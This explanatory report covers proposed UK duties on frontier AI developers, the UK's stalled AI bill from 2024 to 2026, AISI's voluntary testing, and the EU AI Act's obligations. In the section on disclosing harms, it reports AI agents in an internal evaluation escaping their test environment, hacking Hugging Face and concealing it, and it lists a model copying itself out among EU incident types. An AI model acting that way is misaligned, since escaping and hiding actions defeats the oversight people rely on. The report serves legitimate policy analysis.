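# Proposed UK duties on developers of frontier AI models: sharing information, proving safety tests and disclosing harms

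## What are the proposed duties, and what does UK law require now?

Several UK bodies have proposed legal duties for the few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of early December 2026, none of these duties is law. Ministers have promised or suggested binding rules since 2024, and two parliamentary committees called for an AI bill in the autumn of 2026, but the government has not introduced one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

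The UK has no statute imposing these duties, so the government relies on requests. 10 Downing Street's press release of 1 December, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes how Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models by agreement with their developers. A company that refuses breaks no UK law, but in the European Union the AI Act already binds the same developers.

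### The three duties

There is no government draft, so the duties described here are those recommended by committees, peers and research groups. Most of their recommendations for developers fall into three categories.

A duty to share information would require a developer to tell the government that a model exists or is in training, what it can do, and how the company controls it. For example, a company might have to notify a regulator before training a model with far more computing power than it used for its last one, and say when it expects to finish.

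A duty to prove safety testing would require the developer to show its results. Before release, it might have to hand over a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a corporate network without human help. It would also have to explain the method well enough for an outsider to check the result.

The duty to disclose harms covers both dangers that a developer finds and damage that its systems cause. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an example from the summer of 2026. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their testing environment, reached the internet, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. (An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that it uses to carry out long tasks with little supervision.)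 A disclosure duty would have required OpenAI to report the event to a named authority by a deadline.

The same finding can fall under all three duties, but each duty has a different trigger. A developer would have to share information once a model exists, provide safety evidence when it wants to use or release the model, and disclose when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in UK safeguards, several of which correspond closely to these duties: no statutory power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no mandatory incident reporting. Other gaps, such as the lack of a power to halt a deployment, concern what the state could do with the information it received.

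### From training to release

Most frontier models are large language models or were developed from them. A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. At sufficient scale, this training produces a system that can answer questions, translate, write software and plan. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical values, called parameters, which the training process adjusts automatically. Because engineers don't set these values by hand, they can't identify all the model's abilities by reading its code, so developers have to test for abilities and can miss some.

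In training, the developer runs data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and then uses examples and feedback to shape how it responds to instructions and which requests it refuses. Testing begins on unfinished versions and continues after training. During or after testing, the developer deploys the model internally, and staff use it for tasks such as writing code or helping to build its successor. To release the model, the developer can keep it on its own computers and sell access, which allows it to restrict or withdraw the service later. Alternatively, it can publish the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone can copy and run and nobody can recall.

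No bill fixes the points at which the duties would apply. The table gives those that follow from the purpose of each duty.

| Stage | Sharing information | Proving safety tests | Disclosing harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice of a large training run | Results from unfinished versions | Escapes or attacks by a model in training |
| Testing | Access to the model for outside testers | Capability evaluations and their methods | Dangerous abilities found; incidents during tests |
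| Internal deployment | What staff use the model for, and under what controls | Evidence that the controls work | Incidents and near misses inside the company |
| Release | Notice of the date and form of release | The full case that release is safe enough | Harms to users and third parties afterwards |

Much of the British debate is about how far up this table the law should reach. In December 2025 a minister told MPs, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that rules for "the vast majority of AI" should apply at the point of use, because risks take shape there and regulators can most readily act on them. This makes sense because the same model may be harmless in a translation app and hazardous in a hospital, and a health regulator understands hospitals. But the hospital cannot see how the developer trained the model and can do little to correct it. The Hugging Face attack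 also came out of a test, before there was any customer use for a regulator to examine. In June 2026 a peer asked, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), whether the government would consider regulation at the point of development as well. The minister's earlier statement does not rule this out, since it covered only "the vast majority" of AI.

### What AISI can and cannot do

The government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It examines new types of model for harmful capabilities before and after release. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that a public body should do this work because developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality and only governments can run tests that draw on secret national security knowledge. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world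 is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI.

AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. Its early access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though these have given it broad access. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers.

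A month later, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The legal news site Mondaq reported that Anthropic did not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for pre-release testing. Narayan said afterwards that work with the White House had kept AISI's access open. The episode bore out a Commons committee's concern in 2024 that an institute without the power to compel developers might struggle to obtain models, as described in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

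Even with access, if AISI judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, made the related criticism that AISI's technical work has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Testing also cannot settle every question about safety. In a November letter to the Prime Minister, quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems.

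Ministers once proposed to place AISI "on a statutory footing". According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. Such an Act would establish AISI in law, so a minister could not abolish it by decision alone. Without further clauses, it would not require companies to give AISI access.

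### The law that already applies

UK law affects AI developers indirectly. The narrow question here is whether a company must tell anyone if it discovers in its own laboratory that an unreleased model can seize control of a water company's pumps.

Data protection law comes closest to requiring advance disclosure. An organisation planning to process personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people must first assess that risk, and must consult the Information Commissioner's Office if it cannot reduce it. This can apply to a developer that trains on personal data. However, the duty concerns only the risks that data processing poses to individuals, and a model's ability to attack a water company does not depend on anyone's personal data.

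The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on three types of internet service: those where users share content with one another, search services, and services with pornographic content. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* lists these types and explains that it is unclear how far they cover chatbots. Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers extend the regime to AI services. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that ministers may use this power against illegal AI-generated content and against the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes listed in the 2023 Act. Penalties could reach 10% of global revenue.

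The second part of that power is the closest existing law comes to covering dangerous capabilities, since a model that helps a terrorist facilitates an offence. According to Rough, ministers had not used the power by mid-October 2026. It applies to internet services, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff can access.

Under competition and consumer law, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate market power and act against firms that mislead their customers. A developer that advertised a dangerous product as safe might face a case. The power to act against misleading firms would not cover a developer that had not yet sold or advertised anything, because it would not have misled any consumers. The authority began a review of AI models in 2023 and in March 2026 published research on AI agents and consumers, according to RPC's *Part 1*.

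Sector regulators can be stricter within their sectors. A manufacturer that sells software for a medical purpose must show that it meets safety requirements before it goes on the market, and a bank answers to the financial regulators for the systems it uses. Those duties apply because of the software's declared purpose or because the firm is regulated. A general-purpose model has no such declared purpose, and its developer is usually not a regulated firm.

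The company in the example therefore does not have to tell anyone. It may keep using the model internally and may release it, though it may be liable if someone is later harmed. This is an inference from the scope of each law, but it fits the evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee of MPs and peers called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no body to coordinate them, and objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Ministers see the law more favourably. In the Commons in May 2026, one pointed to the rules that apply at the point of use and added that there were "some voluntary requirements on top" (quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*), though voluntary requirements are not legally binding.

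### How a promise becomes an Act

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That promise has political weight but no legal force, so the election did not change those companies' obligations. A government that wants to change them normally announces a bill in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the start of each parliamentary session. The speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026). Ministers may add others during a session, but parliamentary time is short and departments compete for it. Mondaq does not expect the next speech before late 2027.

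Once a minister introduces a bill, each House debates its principle at second reading, examines it line by line in committee, considers further changes at report stage and votes at third reading. If the two Houses disagree on the text, they send it back and forth until one gives way. Royal assent then turns the bill into an Act, though many sections take effect only on dates that ministers set.

Everything above describes a government bill, which benefits from ministers' control of the Commons timetable and usually a majority. Private members' bills, which backbench MPs or peers introduce, lack both advantages, so few become law. Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced one in 2026 to prohibit artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human intellect. Such bills mostly draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers. Select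 committee reports have a similar function. The government customarily replies to them but may reject every recommendation.

An amendment offers a quicker route, because it adds new law to a bill already going through Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water, gained a clause on incidents involving AI agents this way. Peers have tried to go further. Lord Tarassenko sought amendments to the same bill to give AISI statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. However, an amendment has to fit the bill's subject, and rules on biological weapons risk, for example, would fit poorly in a cyber security bill. Amendments without ministers' support also tend to fail in the Commons, even after passing in the Lords.

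Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers make under a power in an Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject these rules but cannot amend them. Such rules are attractive for a technology that changes by the month, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that thresholds, model access and reporting formats should largely stay out of the Act. But an Act may then look complete while obliging nobody to do anything until a minister acts. The new clause on AI agents follows this pattern. When the government tabled the amendment on 19 October, Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would come later.

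## Why has a bill been promised since 2024 but not introduced?

The governments of Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have each said that binding duties on frontier developers may or will be needed, but none has put a bill before Parliament. They have sometimes promised a law and sometimes promised only to consider one, and news reports have more than once reported a possibility as a plan.

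### The Conservative conditions

In March 2023, Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper setting out its policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, who would apply five principles in their own sectors. After a public consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) kept that policy for most AI. Computer Weekly, which dates the document to 6 February 2024, interpreted it as a stronger commitment by the government to regulating AI without specific legislation.

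But the department made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for frontier models. A flaw in such a model can cause harm in every product that depends on it. The document gives the example of a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment software, where neither the health regulator nor the employer may be able to address the cause. The department also doubted that voluntary commitments would hold indefinitely, because companies were competing intensely to release more capable models and their commercial incentives might not match the public good.

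It said binding obligations "could include" transparency (about training data, for example), risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias. They would apply to a small number of developers, and the threshold for inclusion would change as the technology advanced. The department saw only an emerging consensus that testing before release was worth exploring. Its list did not mention reporting incidents to the government.

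The department expected every country to legislate eventually, but it set conditions for doing so in Britain. Ministers would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer enough, that existing legal powers could not fill the gap, and that they could not be confident all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. They would also need a targeted measure that reduced risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. The department set no deadline, so a minister who preferred to wait could always find a condition that the evidence had not yet met.

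On 22 March the government told the House of Lords that it would not legislate in the short term. According to Shoosmiths' *AI regulation*, the government argued that acting too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date.

### The press reports of April 2024

About three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that officials had begun work on a law after all. The most specific claim in the coverage was that developers would have to share their algorithms with the government and provide evidence of their safety testing. These requirements correspond to two of the three duties.

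ITPro's *UK AI regulation* attributes that claim to a single anonymous person, one of the Financial Times' two sources, who said that legislation "may" require these things. City A.M.'s *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models like ChatGPT* used firmer wording, saying the law "would require" them, but added that nothing was final. It also relayed the claim that a law would probably limit the production of large language models.

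Bloomberg's *UK Starts Drafting AI Regulations for Most Powerful Models* (2024) cited its own unnamed sources, who gave a more modest account. They said officials were in the early stages of devising legislation to limit potential harms, no bill was imminent, and a consultation would probably wait until after an AI conference in France. Bloomberg did not report the claim about algorithms and test evidence.

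None of the three articles explains what sharing an algorithm would involve. "Algorithm" could mean a description of the training method, the training software or the model's parameters. A company would risk far more by handing over its parameters than by describing its method.

The government's public position barely changed. The department told City A.M. that all countries would eventually need some AI legislation but that it would not rush, and pointed to its February document for its "initial thinking" on binding measures. Sunak's spokesman gave Bloomberg much the same answer. The reports are therefore good evidence that officials were working on legislation in April 2024, but weak evidence of what it would have contained.

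### Labour's promise

Labour, then in opposition, had been more specific than the government. Peter Kyle, its science spokesman, said that Labour would require frontier developers to report when they intended to train models beyond certain capabilities, to carry out safety testing under independent oversight and to keep their information secure. In February 2024 he also proposed a statutory code requiring companies to share test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

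Labour's manifesto promised binding AI regulation but identified the companies it would cover only loosely and did not describe their obligations. LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported the promise on 13 June 2024. Computer Weekly quotes the full sentence, which also promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The commitment to regulate is still the firmest any party of government has made on the subject, because it does not depend on voluntary measures failing first.

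Labour won the election on 4 July, but its promise was already weaker by the King's Speech on 17 July. Many observers had expected a bill similar to the EU AI Act. Instead, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models (Euronews, 2024). This committed it to look for a suitable law, but not to introduce one in that session.

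The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that AI legislation appeared in the King's Speech but not in the list of bills in the briefing notes that ministers issue with it. Cyber security legislation was listed in the notes, though the speech left it out. It became the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is now before Parliament, while the government has never published a text for the AI measure.

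Kyle became technology secretary in the new government. According to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill*, he had spoken at London Tech Week in June of the voluntary code that applied "at the moment", and in office he planned to make that code law. MLex's *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* reports that the technology minister said developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing as a result. Companies would have run the tests they had already agreed to run, but refusing to do so would have become illegal.

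Such a bill would have been short, and the companies had already accepted its substance, but ministers did not treat it as settled. In MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*, the science minister leaves open the possibility that AISI would keep testing models by agreement.

### The delays of 2025

France held its AI conference in February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. The consultation that Bloomberg's sources had expected did not follow. On 24 February, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had put off the plans as they sought to align with the Trump administration. A Labour source told the newspaper that the government was reluctant to do anything that could make the UK less attractive to AI firms. This is a separate motive, because a government might worry about investment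 even if the US administration did not care about British law.

A dispute over copyright then became attached to the bill. Developers train their models on books, journalism and music, often without the owners' permission. In April 2024, according to Bloomberg, officials had proposed letting companies use this work unless its owners opted out. Technology firms and the creative industries disagreed about the proposal, which was separate from the planned AI legislation.

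By June 2025 the AI bill and the copyright dispute had merged. The chairs of three Commons committees wrote to the technology secretary about a proposed parliamentary working group on AI and copyright. According to a summary of the correspondence (Liaison Committee, 2025), they criticised the haphazard way he had notified them, the lack of consultation and the group's unclear terms of reference. The Liaison Committee published the letter on 10 June under a file name that included "re AI Bill".

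Ministers had also widened the promised bill from a narrow measure on the most powerful models to a comprehensive one that would deal with other AI questions. This made the bill harder to finish. Unlike a law on safety tests, a comprehensive AI law would have met resistance from the creative industries and their supporters in Parliament if it ignored copyright.

The government continued to promise a bill. When an MP asked whether it would establish mandatory testing before deployment, the minister Feryal Clark replied on 8 July that it "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on the manifesto commitment (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament). At the end of August the government was still preparing to consult, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). By then the Ada Lovelace Institute had drawn up five tests for the bill, including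 one on who would decide what counts as safe AI.

In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked the public for evidence on a different proposal. Its *AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes a "sandbox", a supervised scheme in which the government would modify particular rules, under safeguards, so that companies could deploy AI products that those rules hinder. The sandbox is compatible with strict duties on frontier developers, since it concerns different companies and different rules. But the department was now gathering evidence on how to relax regulation for AI, more than a year after the King's Speech had promised to look for ways to impose it.

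The next opportunity was the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, but its programme has not produced a frontier AI bill. Three weeks later the Conservative peer Lord Holmes opened a Lords debate on whether there was a case for an AI bill covering all sectors, and said there was (Parallel Parliament reproduces his speech). He has campaigned for such a law under governments of both parties, and it would cover much more than the duties in Labour's manifesto.

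### The Burnham government

Burnham succeeded Starmer in the summer of 2026 and soon set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister. Vallance reports directly to Burnham. Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce* describes the taskforce's aims as transforming public services and unlocking growth. In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that legislation could follow if voluntary arrangements with developers failed.

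Narayan's condition closely resembles the one in the February 2024 Conservative document. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation unconditionally, so the party had by now moved close to the policy it had campaigned to replace.

The threat became more explicit in September, when LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that officials had told AI firms the UK expected full visibility over new models, and that developers could face legislation to ensure it. The same week, Burnham proposed a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI in his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

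Burnham did not sign a Finland-led declaration, supported by more than 20 countries, that called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without further guardrails, and wanted to assure Trump that Britain would take that approach.

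The fullest statement of his policy came on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
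- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on openness and independent checking largely overlap with the three duties. They also add incident reporting, which neither the manifesto nor Kyle's proposals in opposition mentioned.

The guardrails are principles for other governments to discuss, and Downing Street's wording places no legal obligation on anyone. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the second guardrail as "requiring developers to be transparent", which makes it sound more like a law than it is. In Downing Street's account, Burnham only "asked" for transparency.

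Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) went out the same evening, as did a letter in which AISI had briefed him on the risks. In a press release explaining his position the next day, Downing Street did not promise a frontier AI bill. The only legislation it named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which ministers would add a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. It also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

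Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Cabinet committees settle policy between departments, so this one could approve a bill and resolve disputes over its scope, but it cannot bind a company. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that King Charles was to hold a session on AI principles at the palace on Friday 4 December. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. Ministers presented neither as a step towards a frontier AI bill. Burnham told MPs, according to the same article, that it would be too late to wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 before responding to the problem. That is an argument for acting at home in the meantime, but neither Downing Street nor UA.News reports that he drew that conclusion about legislation.

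### Which explanation fits the dates?

The best-supported explanation is that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington, but this cannot account for the whole delay. Trump took office in January 2025, six months after the first King's Speech. The government may have spent those months preparing, since it was new to office and needed time to draft and consult. The explanation fits well from February 2025, and the events of September 2026 strengthen it. Darren Jones, who served in Starmer's cabinet, said in a post on X reported by Nation.Cymru that ministers would want to remain "in lock step" with the United States partly because Britain has special access to American models.

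AISI tests those models under voluntary agreements, so it could lose access to them if a British law meant to secure that access angered the White House. But relying on voluntary agreements also gives ministers a reason to legislate, because Trump's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from British testers showed how little protection such agreements offer.

The copyright dispute explains less of the delay. It was already under way in April 2024, when officials were treating it separately from the planned AI law, and it did not prevent ministers from introducing Kyle's narrow bill. It became an obstacle only after they decided to widen the bill.

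The wider scope accounts for some of the delay between the summer of 2025 and the King's Speech of May 2026. A comprehensive bill takes longer to prepare, and this one was still awaiting consultation in late August 2025, so it would have struggled to be ready by the following spring. But ministers could have separated the frontier duties from the rest if they had still considered them urgent. They didn't, which suggests the bill had already lost priority when its scope grew. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and no minister has confirmed it.

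Concern for growth appears in more of the record, including the Conservative condition about innovation, the Labour source's remark about attracting AI firms, the AI Growth Lab and the aims of Burnham's taskforce. It is less clear how much a narrow bill would have harmed growth. Kyle proposed no stricter tests than companies had already accepted, and by November 2026 at least one leading developer was asking for legislation. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had set out principles for an AI law that included risk assessments, auditing and independent evaluators. Burnham spoke to him two days before giving evidence to MPs.

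Ministers from both parties have explained the delay by saying that voluntary arrangements are working and that early legislation might lock in the wrong rules. This was easier to defend in 2024, when AISI was new and had only begun testing. It became harder to defend in September 2026, when Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. The Conservative standard was that ministers needed confidence that *all* relevant companies would comply, and by that standard the episode looks like grounds for legislating. Narayan answered that access had remained open, and on that reading his own condition for a law had not yet been met.

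The parliamentary timetable matters most for what happens next. Burnham inherited a legislative programme that Starmer's government set in May, and the next King's Speech may not come until late 2027. Ministers can add a bill before then, and they are still adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A crowded timetable may explain why no frontier bill has had a second reading, but it does not explain why the government has not published a draft for comment, which would take no time in either House.

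## What does EU law already require of the same developers?

The European Union's AI Act already imposes a version of all three duties on the companies that a British law would cover. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Such models, which include large language models, can do many different tasks and be built into many products by other firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them in the EU, so the Act requires these companies to give EU regulators some of what they give AISI voluntarily.

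The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A company's duties therefore depend partly on the release date and type of each model, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explained.

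The duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* separates basic duties for every provider from additional duties for providers of the most advanced models.

### Duties on every provider

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires each provider to keep technical documentation describing how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the type and origin of the training data, the amount of computation used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider has to hand over this documentation only when a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it.

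The developer must also give a separate set of documents to firms that build products on the model, without a regulator having to ask. These must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those firms to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII also requires practical details, such as how to integrate the model and what kinds of input it accepts. This partly addresses the problem of the hospital that cannot see how a developer trained its model, although the developer may still protect its trade secrets.

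Article 53 also covers copyright, which became a point of dispute over the British bill. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs by owners who do not want their work used in training. This duty applies wherever the training took place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out, so a company cannot avoid it by training in the United States. The provider must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

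Companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, do not have to prepare the two sets of documents. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

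The press reports of April 2024 said developers would have to share their algorithms. This may have meant something like the EU's documentation duty, under which developers give the regulator a description of the model's architecture and training process. The EU's basic duties do not require them to hand over the model's parameters.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The full definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on one model.

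Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetical step such as a multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments on which the model trains) and then by six. The six comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that the model needs to process each token, plus four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

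6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the threshold. A regulator can apply this test before anyone knows what a model can do, but it measures capability only indirectly. Article 51 therefore lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes. British proposals include other criteria, which the next section covers.

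Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. A company that has planned a sufficiently large training run may therefore have to give notice before training ends. With the notification, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission may reject that argument. It also publishes a list of the models classed as posing systemic risk.

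Article 55 adds four duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the first two. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that may stem from the model's development. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects this work to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

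The remaining duties concern incidents and security. A provider must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters could run it without the developer's restrictions.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results:

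- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

On this wording, the duty does not cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. The definition also refers to an "AI system", meaning a product that uses a model, although Article 55 applies the definition to providers of models. Developers and regulators could therefore dispute whether the duty covers an unreleased model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

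### What the Code of Practice adds

Phrases such as "state of the art" and "without undue delay" do not tell a company exactly what to do or when. The EU therefore published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and others. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. (The code with more than 180 signatories that appeared in August 2026 is a different one, on labelling AI-generated content.)

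The safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory agrees to write a framework setting out how it will identify and measure risks, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. The signatory has to define the capabilities that would make a model more dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and decide in advance how to respond if a model reaches them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take further measures, which can include holding the model back or withdrawing it.

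Before releasing a model, the signatory applies the framework to it and writes a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It must include random samples of the model's responses in tests, so that officials can check more than the summary scores. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report. The signatory may release the model without waiting for the AI Office to reply or approve the report.

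The Code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders. A company can skip this if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early enough for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter in practice, since few organisations have the expertise and security to test for biological or cyber dangers. Even so, the Code goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but lets the provider do it alone.

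For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
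| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Deaths have the third-shortest deadline because the shorter ones apply to events that can spread while the authorities wait. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits best under cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition does not list.

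OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, according to Arab48. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went well beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. Under Articles 53 and 55, a signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a provider that follows neither the Code nor an official EU standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything. A non-signatory can choose different methods, but it can't point to the Code's fixed procedure when persuading the Commission that they are good enough, and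 it can expect more requests for information.

A company that signs the Code can still be fined for breaching the Act. The Act grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. None yet exists for these duties. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so signing could reduce the amount.

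### The AI Office's powers and the fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office can start by requesting the files that providers must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. AISI has no equivalent power. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that access to models would become mandatory "where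 necessary" from August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A provider needs no permission to release a model, so these powers do not amount to a licensing system. A recall could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

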